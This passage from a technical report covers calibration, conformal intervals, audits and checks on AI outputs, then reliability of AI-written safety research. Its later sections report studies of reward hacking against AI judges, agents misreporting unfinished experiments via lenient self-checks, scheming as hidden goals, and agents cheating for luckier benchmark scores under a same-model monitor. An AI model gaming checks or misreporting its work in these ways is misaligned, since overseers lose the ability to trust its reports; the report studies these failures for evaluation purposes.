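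Under either reading, the firm should stop describing the current intervals as 90% intervals. The next step depends on which reading is correct, and results broken down by date help to decide that. Both rows below add up to 431.

| Covered per 100 cases | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 87 | 85 | 86 | 88 | 85 |
| Pattern B | 91 | 90 | 89 | 82 | 79 |

Pattern A points to an unlucky calibration set. The firm can keep the procedure, pool the 99 old cases with the 500 new ones, and take the 540th smallest of the 599 errors as its new margin. Because the 500 cases then help set the margin, the firm needs different cases for the next test. Pattern B suggests that something changed around April, since coverage fell from 90% to 80.5%, a drop of about three standard errors. Pooling would then mix two populations, so the firm should look for the cause and recalibrate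 on cases from after the change.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups outputs by stated probability and plots the share that were right against the average stated probability. A calibrated system's points lie near the diagonal, and an overconfident system's points lie below it. Each point needs an error bar and a count. An invented test of 500 outputs might give three points:

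| Stated probability | Outputs | Right | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 62% | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 76% | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 88% | 0.07 | 5.6 |

Only the last gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, but it matters most because a firm accepts outputs mainly from the top group. That group's error rate is 12%, more than twice the stated 5%.

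The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|.

Here it is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.056.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half of a system's outputs have a stated probability of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85%, so the two errors cancel and the ECE is 0. Splitting the bin at 0.85 gives an ECE of 0.10. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this cancellation and of sampling error within bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that no estimator of the squared ECE is reliable without assumptions about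 the data.

More bins reduce the cancellation but add noise, and noise raises the ECE because every gap counts as positive. If a perfectly calibrated system states confidences near 0.9, 500 outputs in ten equally filled bins will give an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, and 20 bins will give about 0.05. The firm can estimate the ECE that chance would produce in its own data by simulating verdicts from the stated probabilities a thousand times and computing the ECE each time.

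The effect of binning is often moderate. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed one model's ECE with five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156, and the ranking of the three versions it compared never changed. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on a multi-subject exam shifted by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because the model mostly gave a few round confidence values such as 95 and 100. For such a model, one bin per stated value is the natural choice. For continuous scores, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of outputs and derives the number of bins from the sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 cases.

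A useless score can also have a low ECE, like the constant 0.7 in the earlier comparison of four systems. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence looks well calibrated when accuracy is high. The firm should therefore report the AUROC and the Brier score with the ECE.

### Planting known errors

A firm can test a checker during ordinary work by mixing in outputs that the firm already knows are right or wrong. The firm can then measure how often the checker passes wrong outputs and how often it rejects right ones. The checker, whether a person or a model, must not be able to tell the test outputs from the rest.

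*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) gives a small demonstration from chemistry. In July 2026, Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT a student's results for making adipic acid, with a yield she had verified, and five altered versions of those results. At first, the model found three of the five errors: a product mass that implied a 121% yield, a melting point too low for the pure acid, and a misassigned infrared signal. It missed a shortage of hydrogen peroxide and a volume changed from 2.75 millilitres to 2.75 litres. In the version with the volume error, it calculated a yield of 51.2% and praised the product's purity.

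Lavinda then wrote that her teaching assistant thought something was wrong. The model now found the two errors it had missed, bringing the total to five out of five. In the litre case, however, it noticed the wrong unit but kept the yield of 51.2%, although the corrected yield is about 55.5%. A test should therefore score detection and repair separately. The model also began to doubt the good results. It kept the correct yield but called the melting point "almost too good" when asked to go through the data line by line. Without the good case, the follow-up would have appeared only to improve the model's answers.

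The demonstration shows how to run such a test, but it can't provide error rates. Lavinda ran each case once, with an unidentified model, and judged the answers herself. Three detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate from 15% to 95%, and a single good case gives almost no information about false alarms. The model's answers also included no probabilities, so the test doesn't measure calibration in this report's sense.

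Larger tests plant errors in research papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30 and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A firm should therefore plant omissions too, for example by removing the beam's own weight from the load. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence could have scored 100.

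*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deals with this by including a clean copy of each paper. It also spreads 12 planted errors over three other copies, because a paper full of errors would be unrealistic. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used 90 planted mistakes to measure how many errors its checker finds, and had people review 316 alarms in real papers to measure how many are justified.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so known-bad items are best drawn from real mistakes in the firm's archive, especially those that an earlier check missed. To show at 95% confidence that a checker misses at most 2% of such errors, the firm must test it on 149 of them, and it must catch them all.

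### When right answers become rare

A bound that passed its acceptance test can fail later even if the checker hasn't changed, because the reliability of a pass also depends on the odds that the output was right before it was checked. For example, if a checker passes 90% of right outputs and 2% of wrong ones, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.02, or 45.

| Share of outputs that are right | Share that pass | Passing outputs that are right |
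|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 46% | 98% |
| 10% | 11% | 83% |
| 2% | 4% | 48% |

A firm that measured 98% on routine calculations and then used the same checker on research problems could find that about half of the passing outputs were wrong. Base rates can be this low, as in the experiment described earlier, where the model solved 10% of the open conjectures it attempted.

The middle column gives a warning that doesn't require ground truth. If the share of outputs that pass drops from 46% to 4%, either the outputs have become worse or the checker has become stricter. If planted items show that the checker's error rates are unchanged, the Rogan–Gladen formula converts the new pass rate into a new base rate, which the firm can use to recalculate how reliable a pass is.

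Harder or unfamiliar tasks usually change the checker's rates as well. Brom set a threshold for the decision model Jev in English, so that at least 95% of accepted answers should be right. Jev met that target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Its calibration error was 0.020 on Portuguese voice commands and 0.171 on financial tweets. Ordinary typing errors also caused it to miss the target on news headlines, although overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Monitoring overall accuracy would have missed the problem, so a firm has to measure accuracy among the accepted outputs.

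### Updating the model

A new model needs a new calibration, even if it is better than the old one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, confirmed an earlier finding that code checkers pass a larger share of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's. Suppose the firm's old model is right half of the time and the checker passes 2% of its errors, so an answer that passes is 98% likely to be right. If the new model is right 70% of the time but the checker passes 10% of its subtler errors, an answer that passes is only 95% likely to be right.

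To recalibrate, the firm can run the new model on the inputs of its archived cases and compare the results with the trusted values it already has. This takes almost no work for a beam's sag, but somebody has to read each new derivation or proof. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates in the same way while training a model. It periodically draws fresh answers from the current version to a fixed set of calibration questions and recomputes the conformal thresholds. The archived cases must stay out of the new model's training data, or the model will look better on them than on new work.

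### Keeping the best of many attempts

Many systems generate several attempts and submit one that passes a check. This makes a pass less reliable evidence of correctness whenever the model cannot solve some of the problems.

Suppose the same checker is used with a model that solves half of the problems on 50% of its attempts and never solves the other half. With one attempt per problem, 22.5% of attempts are right and pass, while 1.5% are wrong and pass, so a pass is 94% reliable. If the model instead tries up to 50 times and submits the first attempt that passes, it will almost certainly submit something on the solvable problems, and 98% of those submissions will be right. On each unsolvable problem, a wrong attempt will pass with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The reliability of a pass therefore drops to 0.98 / (1 + 0.64), or 60%.

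Iyengar gives the general formula for one problem. If an attempt is both right and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s, then a system that picks at random among the accepted attempts submits a right answer with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

after N attempts. More attempts raise this towards a/s, but never above it. If the system instead submits the attempt with the highest score, success tends towards the accuracy of outputs at the very top of the score's range. When the score puts some wrong answers there, more attempts make it more likely that one of them wins.

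*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the effect with a small model and 512 school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 21% of the time. Choosing among 32 answers with a perfect checker raised this to 77%. Reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts at random lowered accuracy to 53%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%.

The number of attempts is itself evidence. According to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), the probability that a passing answer is wrong is

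(1 − a) × ε / ρ,

where a is now the model's accuracy on the problem, ε is the share of wrong answers that pass and ρ is the share of all attempts that pass. If only one attempt in 50 passes and ε is 2%, the passes are about as frequent as they would be if every answer were wrong. When human experts rechecked passing answers, the share of wrong ones grew with the number of attempts needed. AI judges underestimated it.

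Adding judges doesn't reliably help. Iyengar shows that, with many attempts, a majority vote makes a pass less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. Suppose one judge passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while a majority passes 90% and 36%. The acceptance rate rises by 12.5% for right answers and by 20% for wrong ones, so the vote makes a pass less reliable. Real judges met this condition on one set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of science questions.

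As with retries in claim filtering, the remedy is to calibrate on the full procedure, so each calibration case includes a problem, all the attempts at it, and the final answer submitted. The firm should also log the number of attempts, include it in the score, and set a maximum, because a bound calibrated for 5 attempts doesn't apply to 50.

### Training against the score

Training a model to get better scores has a similar but stronger effect, because the model itself changes. Suppose 70 of 100 outputs are right and 30 are wrong. The score catches 25 of the wrong ones and passes everything else, so 5 of the 75 passing outputs, or about 7%, are wrong.

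The firm now trains the model to produce outputs that pass. Suppose that, of the 25 errors the score caught, 12 become right answers, 12 become errors that the score misses, and one is still caught. The model now gets 82 outputs right instead of 70. But 99 outputs pass and 17 of them are wrong, so the error rate among passing outputs has risen from 7% to 17%. A firm still using the old bound would see a higher pass rate and conclude that everything had improved.

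An engineer who rewrites the prompt until the scores rise also favours errors that the score misses, though more slowly than training does. The firm should therefore keep at least one check out of training, prompt-writing and selection, and use it only for testing. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same separation for systems that improve themselves, along with a record of every selection, including the rejected candidates.

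That record matters because the risks add up. If each of 200 selections has at most a 0.1% chance of accepting a change that makes the system worse, the chance of at least one such mistake can reach 20%. The paper shows that a majority of independent votes can keep the total risk low. For 200 selections and a total risk of 5%, 151 votes per selection are enough if each vote passes a bad candidate with probability at most 1/3. Answers that fool six of eight judges don't meet that condition, and adding more votes from such judges wouldn't expose them.

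### Adjusting intervals as results arrive

If ground truth arrives soon after each output, the firm can correct its intervals continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that makes the next interval wider after a miss and slightly narrower after a hit. It replaces the fixed miss rate α in split conformal prediction with a working value that changes after each case:

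αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if interval t missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and the paper's γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working value is stable when intervals miss 10% of the time.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data, not even exchangeability. After T cases, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

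(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting value. The proof is short. The working value can never go far below 0, because the interval is then infinite and can't miss, or far above 1, because it is then empty and always misses. Since the working value stays in a limited range, the hits and misses that move it must balance over time.

With a starting value of 0.1, the limit is 181/T, where T is the number of cases. It falls below 5 percentage points only after 3,620 cases, so it is of little use to a firm with a few hundred cases a year. Average coverage over time also gives no assurance about any particular interval. A method that produced infinite intervals on nine days out of ten and an empty interval on the tenth would also have 90% coverage.

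The method also takes time to react. Suppose a change doubles the miss rate at every setting, so the 90% intervals miss 20% of the time. With γ = 0.005, the miss rate falls to about 11% after 230 more cases. A larger γ reacts faster but makes the interval widths fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a successor that adapts to the size of the change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes most existing methods as slow to adapt.

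Gibbs and Candès demonstrated the adaptive method on the volatility of stock prices, which can be checked against the actual outcome every day. For the four stocks they show, the method's coverage stayed near 90%, while the coverage of fixed intervals drifted far from that level, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose those four out of 12 because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method worked well on all 12.

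Late ground truth slows correction. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that with a delay of τ cases, the method splits into τ separate sequences used in rotation, each corrected only from its own results. If a load test result arrives 40 calculations later, the 230 corrections in the example take 9,200 calculations. A delay matters less when past errors remain informative for longer, so 40 cases may be harmless if conditions change over thousands. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) avoids the split by making one correction whenever a result arrives, but part of its error limit grows in proportion to the longest delay.

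Most technical outputs are checked for correctness only if someone pays for it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) develops a method for cases where the correct answer is available only on request. Brom tested a more common arrangement, in which people check every rejected output and a random 5% of the accepted ones. The system was supposed to maintain 95% accuracy among accepted outputs, and new topics appeared partway through each stream of 9,000 items. The table gives the share of later 500-item blocks in which accuracy was below 95%.

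| Method | Blocks below 95% | Labels per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 94% | not given |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 94% | not given |
| Retraining when audits show a problem | 86% | 110 |
| New *Learn then Test* threshold every 500 items | 37% | 302 |

Adaptive conformal inference did no better than leaving the threshold unchanged, probably because a 5% audit provides so few results for updating it. Retraining came late for the same reason, typically about 1,900 items after the change. In a later, exploratory run, a method that re-estimated accuracy at each confidence level and quickly discounted old results reduced the failures to 26%. None of these methods reliably kept the bound valid, so after a change this large, a person needs to decide whether to keep using the model.

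### A schedule of random audits

An audit checks accepted outputs that the firm picks at random after acceptance, so that nobody can prepare them for the audit. Because the selection is random, the observed error rate can be used to estimate the error rate among all accepted outputs, which the withdrawals from the 722 manuscripts can't. Rejected outputs can't stand in for accepted ones because they are harder on average. The firm should still check a few rejected outputs to estimate how many correct answers it is discarding.

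For a firm that accepts about 300 calculations a month and promises an error rate of at most 5%, a reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Before release | 300 fresh accepted outputs and 149 planted errors |
| After release or any change to the model, prompt, tools or checker | The next 100 accepted outputs |
| Every month | A random 10% of accepted outputs, five extra from each named group and ten planted items |
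| Every six months | The full acceptance test, on the cases audited since the last one |

One month's 30 audits can't confirm a 5% limit, because even with no errors the upper bound is 9.5%. The monthly audits are meant to detect a serious decline early. Six months of audits total 180, and if they find four or fewer errors, the upper bound is at most about 5%.

### Withdrawing a bound

The firm can't simply repeat an ordinary 5% test every month, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A running balance that starts at 1 avoids this. After each randomly audited output, the firm multiplies the balance by 3 if the output was wrong and by 0.895 (0.85/0.95) if it was right. The firm withdraws the bound when the balance reaches 20.

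If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1, so the balance doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the audits continue. Three errors in a row would trigger withdrawal, and so would four among the first 16 audits. If the error rate rises to 15%, the balance takes about 45 audits, or six weeks, to reach 20. If the rate rises only to 10%, it takes more than 300 audits. Multipliers of 2 and 0.947, which are better suited to small increases, would reduce that to about 150.

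*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which uses a balance of this kind to monitor a conformal system, shows that late verdicts do no harm if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. In engineering the two are often related, because a suspicious calculation takes longer to settle than a clean one. The firm should therefore set a deadline and count any case still undecided by then as wrong until it is settled.

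Some events should suspend the bound without waiting for the balance:

- Somebody changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the checker, and the 100 follow-up cases aren't complete.
- The share of outputs accepted moves outside its usual range and nobody can explain why.
- The checker passes a planted error of a type it used to catch.
- Engineers start using the system for a kind of work that the calibration set didn't contain.

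A firm that suspends a bound needs a fallback chosen in advance, or people under deadline pressure will keep using the old number. In Tan's wing analysis, some stress values looked favourable, but the evidence that the numerical model had fine enough resolution fell short of what Tan had required beforehand, so the criteria for those values went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing. The firm's fallback could be a full review of every calculation.

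After withdrawing a bound, the firm also has to recheck the calculations it accepted while the bound may already have been false. It can use the audit dates to decide how far back to go. If the March audits were clean but the April audits found errors, it should start with the outputs accepted since early March, and with the groups in which the errors occurred.

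## Findings that no check can settle

An audit needs someone who can tell whether an output was right, as an engineer can for a beam calculation. But suppose the firm loads 30 small welded joints until they crack, and an AI system concludes from the results that a new type of bridge will last 60 years. Every number in its report could be correct and the conclusion still wrong, because the bridge might fail in a way that small joints don't. Experts can disagree about how far the tests apply, and nobody will know whether the bridge lasts 60 years in time to use the result for calibration.

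Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, a task with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People have no written criteria for deciding whether a photo shows a bus either, but they do it reliably, so their verdicts can serve as ground truth. If experts are biased, a calibration set built from their verdicts only teaches the system to predict their opinions. Suppose experts approve 95% of such conclusions, but only 80% of the conclusions are right. The system will learn to state 95% confidence, and every test against expert verdicts will confirm that figure.

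### Why errors in AI-written research may be hard to spot

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next AI model is safe. The final output is a probability that the new model isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can measure this directly, because giving the model a chance to do serious harm would be too dangerous. Researchers instead run honesty tests or study weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the research.

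The plan can fail because a single output is wrong, for example if an agent designs an honesty test that doesn't measure honesty. It can also fail when someone combines the outputs. If they treat correlated errors as independent, the overall probability will be wrong even if each study states its own uncertainty accurately.

Human researchers also make both kinds of error. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons, some better supported than others, why these errors may be harder to spot in AI-written research.

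| Reason | Support |
|---|---|
| Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Some experimental evidence |
| AI systems make mistakes that people don't expect | Argument, with a hypothetical example |
| Agents with the same weights and training data err together | Good evidence that models err together, little that they do so more than human researchers |
| Agents write so many studies that reviewers can't trace the links between them | Argument |
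| Some solutions may rest on reasoning that people can't follow | Prediction about future systems |

The hypothetical example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under test what the test is for.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first reason from mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to win the approval of a weaker AI judge, and the judge's approval kept rising while the share of right answers fell. They also cite earlier work in which training on human feedback encouraged convincing but flawed outputs.

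There is strong evidence that AI-written research contains errors. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unpublished research directions from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, and had each of nine AI agents write a paper on every direction. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. 90 papers didn't match their code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. In 58 of 64 sampled runs, the agent had been too lenient when checking its own work. For example, Claude Fable 5 built its completion check from a faulty list of experiments, so the check reported 41 out of 41 complete although the agent had never run four of the planned experiments.

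Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed on none. GPT-6 Astra also ran the check, which may have biased the results towards its own papers. These results don't show that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones, since an automated checker found all the reported errors and the comparison covered only AI agents.

The argument also relies on the claim that if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI model is safe, the harm could come before the correction. Science often does correct its mistakes, as it did when experiments and the theory of relativity persuaded physicists to give up their decades-long belief that light travels through an invisible "aether". The claim about AI concerns future systems, and its strength depends on whether a dangerous model would give some harmless warning first, the way a bridge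 usually develops visible cracks before it collapses.

AI-written safety research very likely contains undetected errors. It is plausible that these would be harder to find than errors in human research, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

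Now suppose that all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that they all mislead if it is. The chance that all ten mislead is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher. As with the AI checkers that shared a blind spot, each study's own error rate can still be 10%. If x is the chance that a study misleads for some other reason when the assumption is true, then

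0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10,

so x is about 5.3%. The table assumes that these other faults are independent.

| Number of studies | Chance that all mislead, if independent | Chance that all mislead, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

After the second study, further studies of the same kind add almost nothing. Testing the assumption would be much more useful. Suppose a test would expose a false assumption 80% of the time and never reject a true one. If the assumption passes, the chance that it is false falls from 5% to 0.01/0.96, or about 1%, and so does the chance that all ten studies mislead.

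A decision-maker wants the probability that the system is unsafe given ten favourable results. Suppose this probability was 20% before the studies, that misleading studies always report "safe", and that the others are right. With the shared assumption, the probability after the studies is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) = 1.2%.

Treating the studies as independent would give about one in 40 billion.

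Even if nobody knows how the studies are related, the chance that all ten are misleading is at most 10%, because it can't exceed the chance for any single study. Any lower figure requires a claim about how the studies depend on each other.

Comparing studies in pairs isn't enough to establish that they are all independent, since Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group can be dependent even when no pair is. Suppose three studies have four equally likely outcomes: only the first misleads, only the second does, only the third does, or all three do. Each study misleads half of the time, and any two mislead together 25% of the time, as independent studies would. But all three also mislead together 25% of the time, while three independent studies would do so only 12.5% of the time.

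Using fewer studies makes the dependencies easier to see, but if an agent selects the most important ones, the result depends on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture the findings of a large collection. They would score these studies by how well another agent can predict the collection's conclusions from them. People would have less to check, but the studies would also score higher for repeating a mistake that runs through the whole collection.

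### Writing the dependencies down

A Bayesian belief network is a diagram in which each claim is a node and arrows connect claims that affect each other, with numbers for the strength of each effect. For the ten studies, it would have a node for the shared assumption with an arrow to each study, and the calculation would give the 5%. If nobody has noticed the shared assumption, the network will lack that node and the result will still be one in ten billion.

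*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how much work such a network takes. In the version it examines, the user states a probability for each piece of evidence. For each step of the argument, the user also states whether the supporting claims are all needed or are alternatives, how much each one counts, and how much doubt remains apart from them. A typical safety argument with about 360 elements needs up to 971 of these decisions. With sensible default values it needs 480, which would take about 14 hours. These figures come from a model with assumed times, not from observing users. The model also treats arguments as simple trees, so linking one assumption to many studies would add to the work.

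Fourteen hours is a short time to spend on an important decision, so the main difficulty is justifying the numbers. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of an argument that an AI system can't help with cyberattacks. They needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to have 95% confidence in the conclusion, since 0.993⁷ is about 95%. They doubt that anyone could justify figures that high for judgements about the future.

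This calculation assumes that the components are independent. The assumption does little harm because the chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, here 4.9%. The same limit applies to the steps of a derivation. Correlation is dangerous when several studies are supposed to support each other, as in the example with ten studies.

Barrett and colleagues also propose having language models act as an expert panel that supplies the probabilities. This makes the numbers reproducible, but if the models share a misconception, they will repeat it every time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more useful test, in which agents predict sets of related events with known outcomes. If an agent treated the events as independent, its predictions would not match how often they occur together.

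### Tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't

When the real task has no ground truth, researchers can test a method on a substitute task that does. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes one such test, called a "sandwich" test, in which a non-expert uses the method to supervise a model and an expert provides the ground truth by judging the result. At the firm, a trainee could use the method to judge AI conclusions that a senior engineer can check. If it works, the senior engineer might use it on conclusions she can't check.

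Debate is one of the methods researchers test this way. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They selected the judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for a right or a wrong answer didn't help.

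But each question had only two options, so 57.6% isn't far above chance. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be due to chance.

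*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a format in which one model proposes a solution and another criticises it for a judge. On code and logic problems, the format helped the judge in three of five model pairings. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. A firm could check both conditions before using the method, but comparing the critic with the judge requires problems with known answers.

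Debate can also make a judge harder to fool during training. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. This worked only with a word limit on the critiques. Without one, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. The researchers could see this problem because they knew the right answers.

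Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to relying on debate for safety research. Debate can reduce a big question to smaller ones, but someone still has to answer those, such as how relevant an experiment is to a different model. Debate also combines the answers like steps in a deduction, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain and correlated findings. The protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a similar limit. The user accepts a claim only after it passes checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false one. This could give a proper bound, but only for questions that break down into judgements people can make reliably.

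Several specialists can sometimes judge what no single expert can. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from partial verdicts. Suppose each crack has four possible causes, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. A wrong AI answer then has a one in three chance of being the one ruled out. If the AI gives a ruled-out answer for 10% of cracks, its error rate is about 30%. The method assumes that the specialists are right and that the true cause is one of the four.

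### Completed research and forecasts of results

Another substitute is research that people have finished but the model hasn't seen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers judge AI agents' attempts at the same questions, and they rejected both results. This test is close to the real task, but two cases are far too few to calibrate a probability.

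Forecasts of experimental results provide many more cases. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after the models' training data ended. The models answered 14–26% correctly and human experts about 20%. The experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated.

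The models were also more accurate on questions that human experts rated predictable. An expert's rating could therefore serve as an error score for a model's forecast, even if the expert can't make the forecast herself. The models in this test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer current.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. In each test case, the model reads a biological hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, then states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give. Their probabilities were too low overall and changed too much with each new result.

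Training on known outcomes helped a smaller open-weight model, whose best version reached a Brier score of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.82. When the model was trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses didn't. Measured by the Brier score, it kept 70% of its performance in one area and only 26% in another.

The good calibration result needs a qualification because Igoe and colleagues balanced every area so that half of the hypotheses were true. A model that learned to give probabilities averaging about 50% would therefore look well calibrated in a new area too, but in real research the base rate isn't known.

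### When calibration carries over

A probability calibrated on a substitute task is valid for the real one if outputs with the same score are equally likely to be right in both:

P(right | score s, substitute) = P(right | score s, real task).

Nobody can check this directly, because computing the right-hand side requires the missing ground truth. The firm can leave out one kind of substitute task at a time and check whether calibration carries over to it. If it carried over to all 20 independent kinds, the failure rate for kinds like these would be below 14% with 95% confidence. But the real task isn't a random draw from such kinds. The substitutes all have answers that someone can check. Developers can train models on tasks like that, so models may be unusually accurate on them.

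A better justification is a tested reason to expect errors to arise in the same way. If measurements on existing bridges show that cracks grow there as they do in small joints, forecasts about joints provide some evidence about bridges. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that, in AI safety, training a model to predict the results of honesty tests helps only if those tests measure honesty.

Some real findings are settled later. Suppose that 60 of 100 AI-written findings are settled within five years, and 3 of those 60 are wrong, an error rate of 5%. The other 40 could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate for the whole set is between 3% and 43%. Anyone who states 5% for all 100 is assuming that the unsettled findings are wrong as often as the settled ones.

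A method must pass the tests described here, but passing doesn't justify relying on its stated probabilities for findings that experts can't judge. The tests are more useful for ruling methods out. If a method is overconfident on forecasts with known results, the firm has good reason not to trust it where the results will stay unknown.

### Automated researchers with fixed benchmarks

The best evidence that AI agents can already do useful safety research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents worked for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. A separate program scored every attempt on three to five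 benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions.

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all comparisons using simulated conversations. The agents also took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and did so on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy ones.

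This is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that agents trained or selected on a measure will only learn to exploit it. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, since methods optimised on just one didn't generalise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of these attempts produced a reported result. The monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed cheating that the agents would miss too.

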